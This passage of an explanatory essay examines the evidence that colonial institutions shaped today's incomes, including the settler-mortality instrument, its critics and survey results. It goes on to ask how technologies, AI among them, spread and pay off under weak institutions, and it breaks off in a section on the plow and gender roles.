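Acemoglu explains the second step by ordinary settlers' ability to protect themselves. Colonial authorities tried to exploit settlers too, in Australia and in what became the United States. But settlers could often move to open land, and the authorities were less likely to treat them as harshly as native people. Settlers also made policy differ between colonies of the same empire. Britain supported the price of cereals in Kenya, where many commercial farmers were European, and held down the price of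 cocoa in Ghana, where very few were.

These institutions were good mainly for Europeans. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Origins of Shared Prosperity* (2025), Simon Johnson notes that Indigenous people typically fared no better in settler colonies than in extractive ones.

In the third step, new rulers have little reason to pay for replacing the courts and parliament they inherit, and they can use an inherited system of forced labor at once. Guatemala brought back forced labor after independence to supply its coffee growers with workers, and kept it until 1945.

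### What an instrument does

Rich countries can afford better courts, so a correlation between institutions and wealth doesn't show that institutions cause wealth. Researchers can get around this problem with an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through the supposed cause and so lets them estimate that cause's effect.

The island's surveyor gave land titles only to villages in the first half of the alphabet. If villages could refuse a title or buy one privately, 80 percent of the first half might end up with titles, and 20 percent of the second half. Comparing titled and untitled villages would then mislead, because richer villages may be the ones that buy. But a village's name still has nothing to do with its soil, so if farmers earn an average of 136 coins in the first half and 124 in the second, the 12-coin difference must come from the difference in titles. The share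 of villages with titles differs by 60 percentage points, so a title is worth 12 / 0.6 = 20 coins.

The method works only if the instrument changes the supposed cause, which economists call relevance, and affects the outcome only through that cause, which they call the exclusion restriction. The exclusion restriction would fail if the surveyor also dug wells.

Economists also worry about weak instruments, which barely change the cause, because small chance differences in the data then become large errors in the answer. Suppose titles were only 5 percentage points more common in the first half of the alphabet than in the second. A chance difference of 2 coins between the halves would then make a title appear to be worth 2 / 0.05 = 40 coins.

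In the colonial study, the instrument is the death rate that European settlers could expect, instead of the alphabet. It is relevant if it influenced institutions. It meets the exclusion restriction if deaths among Europeans more than a century ago have no effect on income today except through institutions.

### The estimate

The main sample has 64 former colonies. Most of the death rates come from the historian Philip Curtin's work on military records, and those for much of Latin America come from records of Catholic bishops. The rates are annual deaths per 1,000 soldiers, assuming the army replaces each soldier who dies, so a rate can exceed 1,000. Acemoglu and colleagues measure institutions with a score for how safe foreign investments were from government seizure between 1985 and 1995, the kind of score that Glaeser and colleagues criticized.

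The table shows eight of the countries, with incomes calculated from the study's logarithms.

| | European deaths per 1,000 a year | Protection from seizure (0–10) | Income per head, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 8.55 | 9.73 | $17,300 |
| United States | 15 | 10.00 | $27,400 |
| Ethiopia | 26 | 5.73 | $450 |
| India | 48.63 | 8.27 | $1,500 |
| Chile | 68.9 | 7.82 | $11,400 |
| Gambia | 1,470 | 8.27 | $1,400 |
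| Nigeria | 2,004 | 5.55 | $910 |
| Mali | 2,940 | 4.00 | $710 |

The pattern is visible but has exceptions. Ethiopia's low death rate comes from a short, well-managed military campaign. It stays in the study's data even though dropping it would have helped the argument. Gambia was one of the deadliest places for Europeans but has a better score than Chile.

Across the whole sample, a death rate 2.7 times as high (one unit on a logarithmic scale) goes with a protection score 0.61 points lower and a logarithm of income about 0.57 lower. As on the island, the estimated effect is the difference in the logarithm of income divided by the difference in protection score. The study's estimate is 0.94, so one extra point of protection multiplies income by about 2.6.

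Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate this with Nigeria and Chile. If Nigeria's institutions improved to Chile's level, its income could in the long run rise as much as sevenfold. Chile was more than 11 times as rich, so institutions would account for much of the gap but not all. They call sevenfold an upper bound because some of the difference between the two countries' institutional scores may be measurement error.

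The estimate does not depend on the four rich settler countries, since it rises to 1.28 without the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It is 1.07 among 25 British colonies, so the result does not simply reflect Britain having been a better colonizer than Spain or France. But the estimate falls to 0.58 without Africa, and the effect is not statistically significant within Africa alone.

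An ordinary comparison of scores and incomes, with no instrument, gives only 0.52. This is odd, because the usual worry is that such a comparison exaggerates the effect of institutions. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the score measures institutions badly. Random errors in the score make the effect look too small, and an instrument corrects for this. As a check, they used a different measure, limits on the head of government, to correct for the errors in the first, and got 0.87. That supports their explanation, but the estimate based on settler mortality could also be too high because settler mortality affected income by some route other than institutions.

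### The same test with newer data

Johnson repeated the analysis for 63 countries, leaving out Venezuela because it lacks recent income data. He used a revised set of death rates, with British life insurance records for parts of South America and no rate above 250 per 1,000. He also used a different institutional score, the average of ratings for corruption, law and order, and bureaucratic quality, so the sizes of the estimates are not comparable with the original 0.94.

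For each estimate, the table gives a range that remains valid even if the instrument is weak. It also gives the F-statistic, which measures the instrument's strength. A value below 10 is a common warning sign of a weak instrument.

| Countries | Estimate, 1995 | Range | F | Estimate, 2023 | Range | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 63 | 1.07 | 0.75 to 1.68 | 19.4 | 1.03 | 0.80 to 1.32 | 58.5 |
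| Without the four rich settler countries | 1.84 | 1.01 to 7.30 | 5.2 | 1.33 | 0.97 to 1.88 | 29.6 |
| Without Africa | 0.56 | 0.38 to 0.80 | 38.3 | 0.67 | 0.46 to 0.92 | 49.5 |
| All 63, allowing for continent | 0.72 | 0.42 to 1.22 | 10.8 | 0.88 | 0.57 to 1.32 | 17.1 |

None of the ranges includes zero, so if the exclusion restriction holds, we can reject the hypothesis that institutions have no effect. The size of the effect can be much less certain. The 1995 range without the four settler countries runs up to 7.30, which would mean that one extra point multiplies income by almost 1,500. That is implausibly large, but the instrument is too weak to rule it out.

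The 2023 results look stronger, but they don't independently confirm the 2001 study, because they use the same historical death rates and most of the countries that were poor in 1995 are still poor. If settler mortality was a bad instrument in 2001, the 2023 results have the same problem.

The estimated share of income differences that institutions explain has varied between versions of the work. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2000) put the share at about three-quarters across former colonies in the working paper of *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*. Johnson now gives 50 to 70 percent. Acemoglu, using a World Bank index of the rule of law, reports an R-squared of 0.51, a measure of how closely countries' incomes fit the estimated line. He writes that institutional differences may account for as much as 51 percent of the variation in prosperity.

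But Acemoglu warns in a footnote that this does not mean history explains 51 percent, because the fit depends on countries' institutions today, including any changes since colonial times. Settler mortality accounts for 41 percent of the variation in the rule of law index, and he says only that this much "may have colonial roots". A country's present rulers could be responsible for much of the rest.

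### Borrowed death rates

Albouy (2012), in a comment also titled *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, checked where the death rates came from. Only 28 of the 64 countries had a rate from within their own borders. For each of the other 36, the original study used a rate from a country that supposedly had similar diseases.

Some of the borrowed mortality rates are hard to defend. Three French campaigns in western Mali supplied the rates for seven countries: 2,940 for Mali itself, 400 for Niger, and 280 each for Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Gabon, Angola and Uganda. Albouy suspects that old colonial names caused confusion, since Curtin listed some of these campaigns under territories that had once included Niger or Burkina Faso as well as Mali. That would not explain the rate for Uganda, which is in East Africa.

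The study also multiplied a two-month death rate by six to get Mali's yearly figure. The deaths came from a yellow fever epidemic in 1878, which killed 49 percent of a French force in those two months. But survivors of yellow fever are immune, and Curtin thought the loss over a full year would have been about the same.

The Latin American figures are based on the deaths of 19 bishops. A study of church records had counted 4, 5 and 10 deaths over ten years in cool, medium and hot regions, among 24 to 31 bishops in each. The death rates were not reliably different from each other, or from those of Swedish men of similar age. Acemoglu and colleagues multiplied the rates by 4.25 to match the death rate of French soldiers fighting in Mexico in the 1860s, and applied them to 16 countries. Chile is one of these countries, so even the comparison between Chile and Nigeria depends on the bishops' death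 rates.

In their published reply, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012) object that Albouy's remedy discards almost 60 percent of the sample, including all of Latin America, despite plenty of other information about how Europeans fared there. This is a fair complaint about the remedy but a weaker defense of the original numbers, because if better information existed, the study could have used it.

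Dropping the 36 countries barely changes the link between mortality and institutions, which goes from −0.61 to −0.59 and remains statistically significant. The link becomes too weak to distinguish from chance only when Albouy also controls for other factors such as latitude, continent or malaria.

### Soldiers on campaign

Soldiers on the march drank dirty water and slept in poor shelter, so they died of disease much more often than soldiers in barracks. Typhoid deaths typically rose by more than 600 percent during a campaign. The original study mixed barracks and campaign death rates, using barracks rates for the United States and Canada and campaign rates for most of the poorer countries.

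North Africa shows how much this can matter. The rate for Malta, an island near Tunisia, is 16.3, lower than for French soldiers in France. The rates for Tunisia, Egypt, Algeria and Morocco, all from campaigns, are between 63 and 78. Curtin thought the two shores of the Mediterranean had much the same climate, and blamed the high Algerian figure on the French conquest. If poor countries tend to have campaign rates, mortality will seem to predict poverty even where the places were equally healthy.

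When Albouy controls for whether the mortality rates come from soldiers on campaign or, in a few cases, from African laborers, the coefficient linking mortality to institutions weakens from −0.61 to −0.45. When he also drops the rates borrowed from other countries, it weakens to −0.35, which could be due to chance. The instrument is then so weak that in most of his tests the confidence interval for the effect of institutions on income includes every number, positive or negative.

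The authors reply that Albouy classified campaigns inconsistently and that modest corrections undermine his result. They also attribute his results for the smaller sample largely to Gambia, the deadly colony with the high score, according to *Seeking Scientific Consensus* (Buchner, Rose and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed economists about the dispute. Leaving out Gambia, or capping the highest death rates, gives estimates similar to the original ones even with the other countries dropped.

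A ceiling on mortality rates makes sense because someone who refuses to move to a place where a quarter of newcomers die each year will hardly be more reluctant if three-quarters do. It also reduces the distortion from extreme figures such as Mali's. Albouy calls the ceiling ad hoc and objects that it removes much of the variation within Africa.

Albouy is right that the ceiling removes differences within Africa, but those were the least reliable part of the data. With a ceiling, the study depends more on broad contrasts, such as the one between West Africa and New Zealand. Albouy accepts that West Africa and the Caribbean were clearly unhealthy for Europeans. But West Africa and New Zealand also differ in almost everything else, so the study avoids the problem of bad data only by relying more heavily on the exclusion restriction.

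### What else settlers brought

Glaeser and colleagues argued in 2004 that settlers brought their skills and education to the colonies as well as their institutions. If those skills and education made the colonies rich, low settler mortality would predict high income even if institutions had no effect.

Johnson replies that the best-educated Europeans mostly did not go to the settler colonies. Many early migrants to America were indentured servants, and many to Australia were convicts, most of them not fully literate. The officials and merchants who ran India or the slave trade had much more schooling, and they built some of the most extractive institutions in history. On this view, settler countries later educated their people because they had inclusive institutions, while in places where a few Europeans ruled millions of others, the rulers had political reasons not to educate them.

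This is a good answer to the claim that settlers arrived with more education, but they may still have valued schools, built them early and grown rich largely for that reason. Johnson treats the schools as a result of the institutions, whereas Glaeser and colleagues think education improves institutions. Settler mortality cannot resolve the disagreement, because it would predict both institutions and schooling, and one instrument cannot separate the effects of two or more causes.

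In the original study, Acemoglu and colleagues tested for other routes by which settler mortality might affect income. In one test, they used the European share of the population in 1900 as the instrument and found no evidence that mortality had a separate effect on income. But if settlers brought useful skills, the European share would be as bad an instrument as mortality, and both would give similar, wrong estimates. Acemoglu and colleagues advise caution for this reason. They also controlled for the share of people of European descent in 1975, which made almost no difference to the estimate.

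A country that wanted to copy the settler colonies would concentrate on courts and limits on government if one side of this disagreement is right, and on schools if the other is.

### Climate and disease

The economist Jeffrey Sachs and several colleagues argued that tropical disease itself keeps countries poor. If malaria killed settlers in 1800 and still makes workers ill, settler mortality partly measures today's disease and fails the exclusion restriction.

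Acemoglu and colleagues answer that these diseases were far more dangerous to newcomers than to local adults. People who grow up with malaria usually develop some immunity by about age five, and people who survive yellow fever are immune for life. Indian troops serving with the British army in Bengal and Madras died at rates of 11 and 13 per 1,000, while British troops in the same places died at rates between 70 and 170. The rate for British troops at home was 15, slightly higher than for the Indian troops.

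These figures are persuasive about adult deaths, but disease can hold back an economy without killing adults. Malaria kills many young children, and adults with immunity can still fall ill. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore also controlled for present-day health. Their estimate of the effect of institutions fell from 0.94 to 0.69 when they controlled for malaria, and to 0.55 when they controlled for infant mortality, which also had a marginally significant effect. They think these lower figures understate the effect of institutions, because badly governed countries fail to control disease. That is plausible, and even 0.55 would make a country with Chile's score more than three times as rich as one with Nigeria's.

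John McArthur and Sachs accepted that institutions mattered but found that health and geography did too. Acemoglu and colleagues traced this finding to the inclusion of Britain and France, which were never colonies in the relevant sense. Without those two countries, only institutions were significant. They also tried a different instrument, whether a place had ever had yellow fever epidemics. Yellow fever has mostly disappeared, so it is unlikely to keep a country poor now. With this instrument, the estimated effect of institutions was 0.91, almost the same as the original.

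Another reason to doubt a simple geographical explanation is that many tropical areas were richer and more densely populated in 1500 than the temperate areas that Europeans later settled. Their latitude has not changed since, so latitude alone cannot explain why they were rich then and are poor now. The same climate could still help one kind of economy and hinder another, but Johnson reports that more sophisticated theories of this sort, such as one about farming methods that suited temperate regions, lack statistical support.

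Johnson thinks geography mattered a great deal, because it determined where Europeans could live and so which institutions they built. This makes the study awkward evidence for the view that societies choose their futures. If it is right, institutions explain much of the gap between Nigeria and New Zealand, but mosquito-borne disease strongly influenced which institutions each country got.

### Neighbors that resemble each other

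Statistical tests usually treat each country as a separate piece of evidence, but neighboring countries tend to share a climate, a religion and a history, so they partly duplicate each other's evidence. Timothy Conley and Morgan Kelly (2025), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, argue that many studies of persistence don't account for this and so greatly overstate the certainty of their results. Artificial data whose only pattern is that nearby places have similar values will often seem to explain a modern outcome.

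To see why, suppose the 64 countries consist of 16 groups of four identical countries. The data then contain only 16 independent observations. The usual formula for the standard error divides by the square root of 64, which is 8, when it should divide by the square root of 16, which is 4. The true standard error is therefore twice the reported one. A result that appears to be three standard errors from zero, and so very unlikely to be due to chance, is actually one and a half standard errors away, which could easily happen by chance.

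The settler mortality data have an obvious version of this problem, because the 64 countries share only 36 different mortality rates. When Albouy corrects for this sharing, the standard error of the estimated link between mortality and institutions rises from 0.13 to 0.17. The estimate is −0.61, so it remains clearly statistically significant. But the correction doesn't account for any similarities between countries with different rates.

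The link would stop being statistically significant at the 5 percent level if the standard error rose to about 0.31. That would require the 64 countries to contain only as much information as about 11 unrelated ones, which could be true of a sample made up mostly of West Africa, East Africa, North Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and southern Asia. The best evidence against this is that Johnson still finds an effect after allowing for differences between continents, although it is smaller in both years.

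### The mining draft in Peru

Comparing places within one country avoids many of these difficulties. From 1573 to 1812, under a system called the mita, Spain forced more than 200 Indigenous communities in what are now Peru and Bolivia to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Melissa Dell, 2010) compares districts just inside the mita area with districts just outside it. The two sides had similar terrain and people, and they have had the same national government for two centuries.

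Dell found that households inside the old boundary consume about 25 percent less than those outside it, and that children inside it are about 6 percentage points more likely to have stunted growth. Settler mortality, European education and tropical disease cannot easily explain a difference between neighboring districts. Dell's finding is therefore much cleaner evidence that an extractive institution can do harm long after it has ended, and Johnson cites it as part of the case for continuity.

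Dell's mita study fits the contrast between inclusive and extractive institutions less neatly. Spain kept large landowners out of the mita districts because they would have competed with the mines for labor. Large estates developed outside the boundary instead, and Dell suggests that their owners had the influence to obtain roads and other public goods. So the better-off side had a local elite whose own interests included a road to market, rather than inclusive institutions in any ordinary sense.

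The effect in Peru is also far smaller than the sevenfold difference between Nigeria and Chile. The two numbers measure different things, because both sides of the Peruvian boundary now have the same national laws and courts, and comparing the two sides misses the effects of those laws and courts. But the Peruvian result suggests that when researchers can rule out most confounders, the lasting effect of an old institution may be a moderate disadvantage rather than an enormous one.

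### What economists make of it

Buchner and colleagues asked 352 researchers about the dispute in the spring of 2024, a few months before Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson won the Nobel prize. They recruited most respondents from people who had cited the original study, Albouy's comment or related work. Many were senior economists. Respondents read a short summary of each side and placed themselves on a scale from full agreement with the original authors to full agreement with Albouy. Fifty-one percent leaned toward Albouy, 38 percent toward the original authors, and 11 percent were neutral. The answers covered the whole scale, with no cluster around any position.

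The same respondents overwhelmingly agreed that institutions matter for development, which the 2025 version of *Seeking Scientific Consensus* says could probably be called a consensus. Their answers were spread almost evenly on the specific claim that settler mortality shaped institutions that still affect countries today. Reading the summaries made 20 percent of respondents less convinced by the original study and 8 percent more convinced.

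Only about 10 percent of the researchers contacted individually took part in the survey, and skeptics may have been keener to answer. Many respondents had known the original study well but not the criticism. Still, a strikingly large number of specialists accept the conclusion without accepting the most famous evidence for it. They may have other grounds, such as the case of Korea or evidence like Dell's, and some may simply find the conclusion obvious.

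Colonies that were healthier for Europeans tend to have better-rated institutions and higher incomes today, and this pattern holds with newer income data and without the four rich settler countries. It is hard to believe that institutions played no part in it. The size of their effect is uncertain, because the 0.94 estimate depends on doubtful death rates and on the assumption that settlers affected growth only through institutions. The sevenfold figure for Nigeria is therefore too uncertain to treat as a measurement.

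Even a perfect estimate would not tell a reformer what to change. Acemoglu and colleagues describe institutions in their study as largely a "black box". Their results suggest that Nigeria would gain from making property safer, but don't show which law or reform would do it. The researchers also deny that colonial history fixes a country's fate, and cite Japan after 1868 and South Korea in the 1960s as countries that gained from improving their institutions. But neither example is part of the study's evidence. The study, like the comparison of the two Koreas, concerns differences much larger than a single new law could make.

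## Differences between places and changes over time

Comparisons of the two Koreas, or of former colonies, hold the technological frontier fixed, so an economist who relies on them will attribute none of the differences to changes in that frontier. A historian who follows one country for two centuries may see technology change much more than institutions. Britain had a parliament, independent courts and private property in 1820 and still has them, though far more people can now vote. The historian will probably attribute most of Britain's growth to steam, electricity and chemistry.

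A chart in Johnson's Nobel lecture is consistent with both views. It plots the incomes of former colonies against the death rates of early European settlers, once for 1995 and once for 2023. The slope of the line barely changed, from −0.57 to −0.61, so the places that had been deadliest for settlers were about as far behind as before. But the whole line moved up because income per head had risen almost everywhere. The colonial-origins research depends on the slope, while worldwide technical progress would raise the whole line.

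### When each cause needs the other

Suppose income per head, in thousands of dollars, depends only on a country's institutions and on the technology of the time.

| | Technology of 1820 | Technology of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak institutions | 1 | 2 |
| Good institutions | 2 | 40 |

A country with weak institutions and old technology has an income of 1. Modern technology alone would add 1, and so would good institutions alone. Both together would add 39, so 37 of that gain depends on having both.

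There is no single correct way to divide that 37. If the country gets modern technology first and reforms its institutions later, technology seems to have added 1 and institutions 38. If the reforms come first, the numbers swap. An economist could average the two results and give each cause 19.5, but nothing in the table makes this division more accurate than the others.

Using ratios instead of dollars doesn't remove the problem. Each cause alone doubles income, so the two together would multiply it by 4 if neither changed the other's effect, but they multiply it by 40.

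Real history has a similar pattern. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) uses Angus Maddison's estimates to compare a group of 17 "Western" countries, which includes Japan, with the rest of the world. In 1820 the Western group was 1.9 times as rich as the rest. By 2000 its income had grown 18.5-fold, while income elsewhere had grown almost fivefold. If non-Western income in 1820 is set to 1, non-Western income in 2000 was about 5, and Western income rose from 1.9 in 1820 to about 35 in 2000. Of the 34 units between the lowest and highest figures, growth in the poorer group accounts for about 4 and the 1820 gap for about 1. The remaining 29 can't be attributed to either cause alone.

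Being Western is a crude proxy for having good institutions, and a lot besides technology changed in 180 years, so these figures are only an illustration. But they suggest that the invented table is too pessimistic about badly governed countries, since income outside the West grew almost fivefold, while in the table it only doubles.

### Why nobody can measure the shares

Biologists had the same argument about genes and environment. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin 2006, a reprint of a 1974 article) gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one makes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't tell who contributed more by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

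Researchers usually avoid this difficulty by studying differences. For example, they ask how much of the variation in height across a population goes with variation in genes, rather than how much of one person's height comes from genes. The standard method, analysis of variance, squares each case's distance from the average, adds up the squares, and divides the total among the causes. Lewontin objects that the answer depends on which cases happen to be in the population.

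The four incomes above illustrate his objection. The next table gives the shares a researcher would calculate from three different samples. Some rows don't add up to exactly 100 percent because of rounding.

| Sample | Technology | Institutions | The two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of all four cases | 34% | 34% | 31% |
| Both dates equally, but nine in ten countries have good institutions | 82% | 10% | 9% |
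| Both kinds of country equally, but nine in ten cases are from 2020 | 10% | 82% | 9% |

The economy works the same way in all three rows. But a researcher with data mostly from well-governed countries will conclude that technology matters most, and one with mostly recent data will conclude that institutions do.

Removing one source of variation can also increase the variation overall, so giving every country the same technology can make the world more unequal. In the sample with equal numbers of all four cases, the variance of income is 276. If every country had the technology of 2020, the variance would rise to 361, because among the countries that lack it, income would rise by 1 in the badly governed ones and by 38 in the others.

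Lewontin worried most about the argument that if differences in a trait are mostly genetic, changing the environment can't do much about it. He answered that a trait can be completely heritable in one population and still change completely after a simple change in the environment. Likewise, even if institutions accounted for every difference in income between today's countries, a new technology could still make all of those countries much richer. Acemoglu's figure of 51 percent and Johnson's range of 50 to 70 percent describe the current mix of countries, so nobody can use them to work out how much of AI's effect will depend on institutions.

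Lewontin accepts that credit can be divided among causes whose effects simply add up, so that a change in one makes the same difference whatever the level of the other. In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober separated two questions that people often confuse. The first is how much each cause contributed to a result, which makes sense for two forces pushing on the same object but not for the mortar and the bricks. The second is how much difference a change in one cause would have made, which has an answer even when causes interact, provided someone specifies the change and the starting point. In the example, reforming institutions was worth 1 in 1820 and is worth 38 now. The second question, which is the one leverage describes, is the useful one for anyone deciding what to do about AI.

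### Longer lives without higher incomes

Technology and institutions seem to depend on each other much less for improving health than for raising incomes. In the 1930s, people in rich countries lived far longer than people in poor ones. By 1980 much of that gap had closed, but the income gap between the same groups of countries had not. Johnson, who reproduces these trends from his 2007 work with Acemoglu, attributes the improvement in health to new drugs and vaccines, which rich countries had from the 1940s and poor countries got soon afterward, along with better public health measures. He thinks incomes failed to converge because extractive colonial institutions largely survived independence.

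The demographer Samuel Preston tried to estimate how much of the gain in life expectancy came from higher incomes. He plotted life expectancy against income per head for different dates and found that the curve had moved upward, so life expectancy at a given income was higher in the 1960s than in the 1930s. Suppose a country's life expectancy rose from 40 to 55 while its income doubled. If a doubling of income on the old curve went with 3 extra years, income explains 3 of the 15 years and other factors explain the remaining 12.

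Preston attributed 75 to 90 percent of the worldwide gain in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s to factors other than a country's own income, according to *Contribution of Economic Factors to Declines in Mortality during the Twentieth Century*, AcaWiki's summary of his work. He thought these factors were mainly public health and medical technology. He also argued that life expectancy in England would have risen from 50.4 years in 1905 to 69.6 in 1975 even if living standards had not improved.

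*Health income and the Preston Curve* (2022) confirms the upward shift with data covering 150 years. Life expectancy rose steadily between 1920 and 1970, even though average incomes stagnated or fell in many countries between 1914 and 1950. The study attributes a significant part of the gains to medical knowledge, and some to economic growth and publicly provided health care.

These gains depended on public provision, which is itself an institution, but they didn't require the institutions that Acemoglu and Johnson emphasize. A government can vaccinate children without holding elections or respecting property rights. North Koreans have perhaps a twenty-eighth of South Koreans' income, but their life expectancy is only about ten years shorter.

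Part of the contrast comes from the measures themselves, since income can grow fortyfold and life expectancy can't. Preventing deaths in infancy adds decades to the average, but once a country has prevented most of them, further gains depend on slower progress against cancer and heart disease. Poor countries were therefore likely to catch up in life expectancy once they had the basic methods. Still, they could have failed to get or use those methods, as they did with many other technologies.

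Better health also made populations grow, because fewer children died. Even if a vaccine works equally well everywhere, a government still has to find schools, land and jobs for the people the vaccine saves. Johnson cites his work with Acemoglu and Leopoldo Fergusson suggesting that population growth was more likely to lead to social conflict where institutions were weak.

### Technologies arrive sooner but spread less

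Most technologies have had much less equal effects than vaccines. Comin and Mestieri studied 25 technologies in up to 139 countries over two centuries. For each technology, they measured separately how late it arrived in each country and how widely people used it afterward.

Comin and Mestieri's method relies on the shape of the curve that a technology's use follows as it spreads. Use grows quickly at first and then more slowly. If a country's curve has the usual shape but begins later, the technology arrived late. If the curve stays lower in the long run, people use the technology less. Poorer countries buy less of everything, so the method adjusts for income and counts use as low only if it is low for a country of that income.

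| | Invented | Average delay before adoption | Use in the average country, relative to the West |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 83% |
| Modern mail | 1840 | 43 years | 73% |
| Telephones | 1876 | 49 years | 34% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
| Kidney transplants | 1954 | 14 years | 78% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 years | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

Delays in the arrival of new technologies have shrunk everywhere, and fastest outside the West. But the gap in use between the West and the rest of the world is generally wider for newer technologies. In Comin and Mestieri's model, these two trends together reproduce about 75 percent of the growth in the income gap since 1820. Late arrival explains half of the divergence in the nineteenth century, while low use explains the divergence in the twentieth. If the gap in use had stayed at its preindustrial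 level, the West's relative lead in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

This account describes how incomes diverged but doesn't explain why. The measure of technology use reflects everything that might reduce it, including special taxes, lobbying by threatened industries, bad roads and a lack of credit. It may also reflect sensible choices, since a farmer who can hire workers cheaply has less reason to buy a combine harvester.

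Comin and Mestieri doubt that institutions are the explanation, because they think the quality of institutions has converged over the past 200 years. By contrast, Johnson reports that, on his measure, the gaps between groups of former colonies with low, high and extremely high settler mortality barely changed during the twentieth century. The two claims cover different periods and countries, so both could be true.

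Institutions could explain a growing income gap even if institutional gaps stayed the same. In the two-by-two example, institutions do not change between 1820 and 2020, but the difference they make rises from 1 to 38. This would explain the pattern of technology use, however, only if newer technologies depended more on good institutions than older ones did. Comin and Mestieri looked for differences between old and new technologies, such as how much capital they require, and found none that looked like a promising explanation. They did not directly test for dependence on courts or secure property.

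In slides from an earlier version of the work, Comin and Mestieri (2014) suggested that the missing factor is know-how. People learn to use a technology productively by using it, and what they learn makes the next one easier to learn. Countries that industrialized early therefore kept getting better at using new technology, while other countries fell further behind.

Newer data suggest that the trend may have reversed. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) adds six technologies, including solar power and three generations of mobile networks. It too finds a widening gap in use for technologies invented before 1990, but the gap narrows for those invented since. Use of 4G in developing countries is 135 percent of the level in advanced economies.

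That result is weaker than it looks, because the only technologies in the sample invented after 1990 are mobile networks, which Fink and colleagues measure by how many people live within reach of a signal. A farmer with 4G coverage but no phone counts the same as someone who runs a business on a phone. In the same study, developing countries reach only about 43 percent of the level of advanced countries for mobile phones and the internet. A phone company can cover a whole valley with one tower, but getting everyone there to use the internet well is much harder.

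Fink and colleagues also faced a version of Lewontin's problem. Country alone explained 28 percent of the variation in delay. When they included technology as well, the share clearly due to country fell to 14 percent. Another 14 percent could be due to either country or technology, because the data cover different technologies in different countries.

### What lets a technology work under bad institutions

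A foreign donor can afford to buy a vaccine for a whole country. A nurse can give it in a minute, and it then works for years without electricity, spare parts or a functioning court. In a poor country, a car costs a family years of savings and is of little use without roads, fuel and mechanics, which economists call complements. Institutions affect most complements. A corrupt ministry may not maintain the roads, and a mechanic may not open a garage if the police are likely to demand bribes.

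A technology's price, ease of delivery and need for complements therefore strongly affect whether its benefits depend on institutions. Rulers' attitudes also matter. Few dictators have reason to fear a measles vaccine, but the Habsburg government feared that railways would bring revolution.

The table fits these ideas only roughly. Cars score low, as expected, but kidney transplants score 78 percent even though they need surgeons, blood banks and expensive drugs. That is probably because Comin and Mestieri had usable estimates for only 24 countries, and places that can perform transplants tend to be fairly rich. Mobile phones are cheap and easy to deliver, but score no better than electricity. A technology can reach nearly everyone and still be worth far more to people who have good schools, banks and employers.

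Johnson says growth is possible under extractive institutions partly because technology from more inclusive countries, such as cars, radio, aircraft and the internet, spreads everywhere. So bad institutions reduce the benefits of an invention without eliminating them, and the reduction can range from small to enormous depending on the invention.

### How AI compares

Training a leading AI model is very expensive, but a user in Lagos does not have to pay for that training. Some uses, such as a short conversation, cost almost nothing, though long tasks by teams of AI agents can still be expensive for a small firm in a poor country.

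Generative AI services are easy to deliver wherever there is an internet connection. According to Fink and colleagues, more than 70 percent of traffic to these services came from the United States at launch, but only about 25 percent did a month later. Railway and telephone networks could not have spread that quickly. But AI is easier to take away than a vaccine, because a government can block a website or cut the connection, as North Korea does, and a company can withdraw its service from a country. Models that people can download and run on their own machines are harder to withdraw, but they need better hardware.

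The need for complements varies most by use. A student who wants help with algebra needs only a phone and some time. A patient can get good medical advice by phone too, but if she needs an antibiotic, she also needs a pharmacy that stocks real ones. A factory owner who wants to automate needs reliable power, equipment, money to invest and some confidence that nobody will seize the profits. Automation also saves less where wages are low. AI could therefore bring large gains in learning and health to badly governed countries while adding much less to their output, somewhat as medicine did in the twentieth century.

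AI may also supply some of its own complements. A small firm that can't find an accountant, an engineer or a translator could use AI to do part of their work. If Comin and Mestieri were right in 2014 that a lack of know-how has kept poor countries from using technology well, AI could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries more than any earlier invention, because it can teach people to use both itself and other technologies. If the main obstacle is that officials take whatever a successful firm earns, better advice won't help much, and AI could widen the gap as earlier technologies did. Evidence on past technologies doesn't settle which obstacle matters more, and many countries probably face both.

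The features that help AI do good under bad institutions can also help people do harm with it. A fraudster who wants to send a million convincing messages needs little besides the AI, an internet connection and a list of addresses. He can work from a country without effective police and defraud people in a country with excellent police.

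## Whether technology shapes the institutions themselves

Dividing the credit between technology and institutions is even harder if technology helped create the institutions. Suppose farmers in a dry valley can grow crops only with canals, the families who own the canals come to rule the valley, and their rule costs each farmer 50 coins a year. Abolishing the families' privileges would give each farmer 50 coins, so bad institutions can explain the whole loss. But the canals can explain it too, because the families would never have gained power if the valley had had enough rain. Both explanations are right, since the canals caused the loss by bringing the families to power.

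The economist's answer is more useful to a reformer in the valley today, who can't change the rainfall, but the historian's is more useful to people who have not yet built their canals, which is roughly the situation with advanced AI.

### The plow and women's work

A plow takes much more upper-body strength than a hoe, and it is hard to watch small children while driving oxen. In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup argued that men therefore took over the fields in societies that used plows, and that this division of labor led to a belief that women belong at home. In *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013), Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn tested this by estimating what share of each country's people had ancestors who used the plow.

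Women's participation in the labor force averages 51 percent across 165 countries. It is 12.4 percentage points lower in a country where everyone's ancestors used the plow than in a similar country where nobody's did. Women in countries whose people descend from plow users also own fewer firms and hold fewer seats in parliament.

Societies that already wanted women at home might have been quicker to adopt the plow. Alesina and colleagues therefore used the crops that suited each people's land as instruments for plow use, since wheat, barley and rye benefit much more from plowing than sorghum and millet do. This gives a larger estimated effect, 21.6 points.

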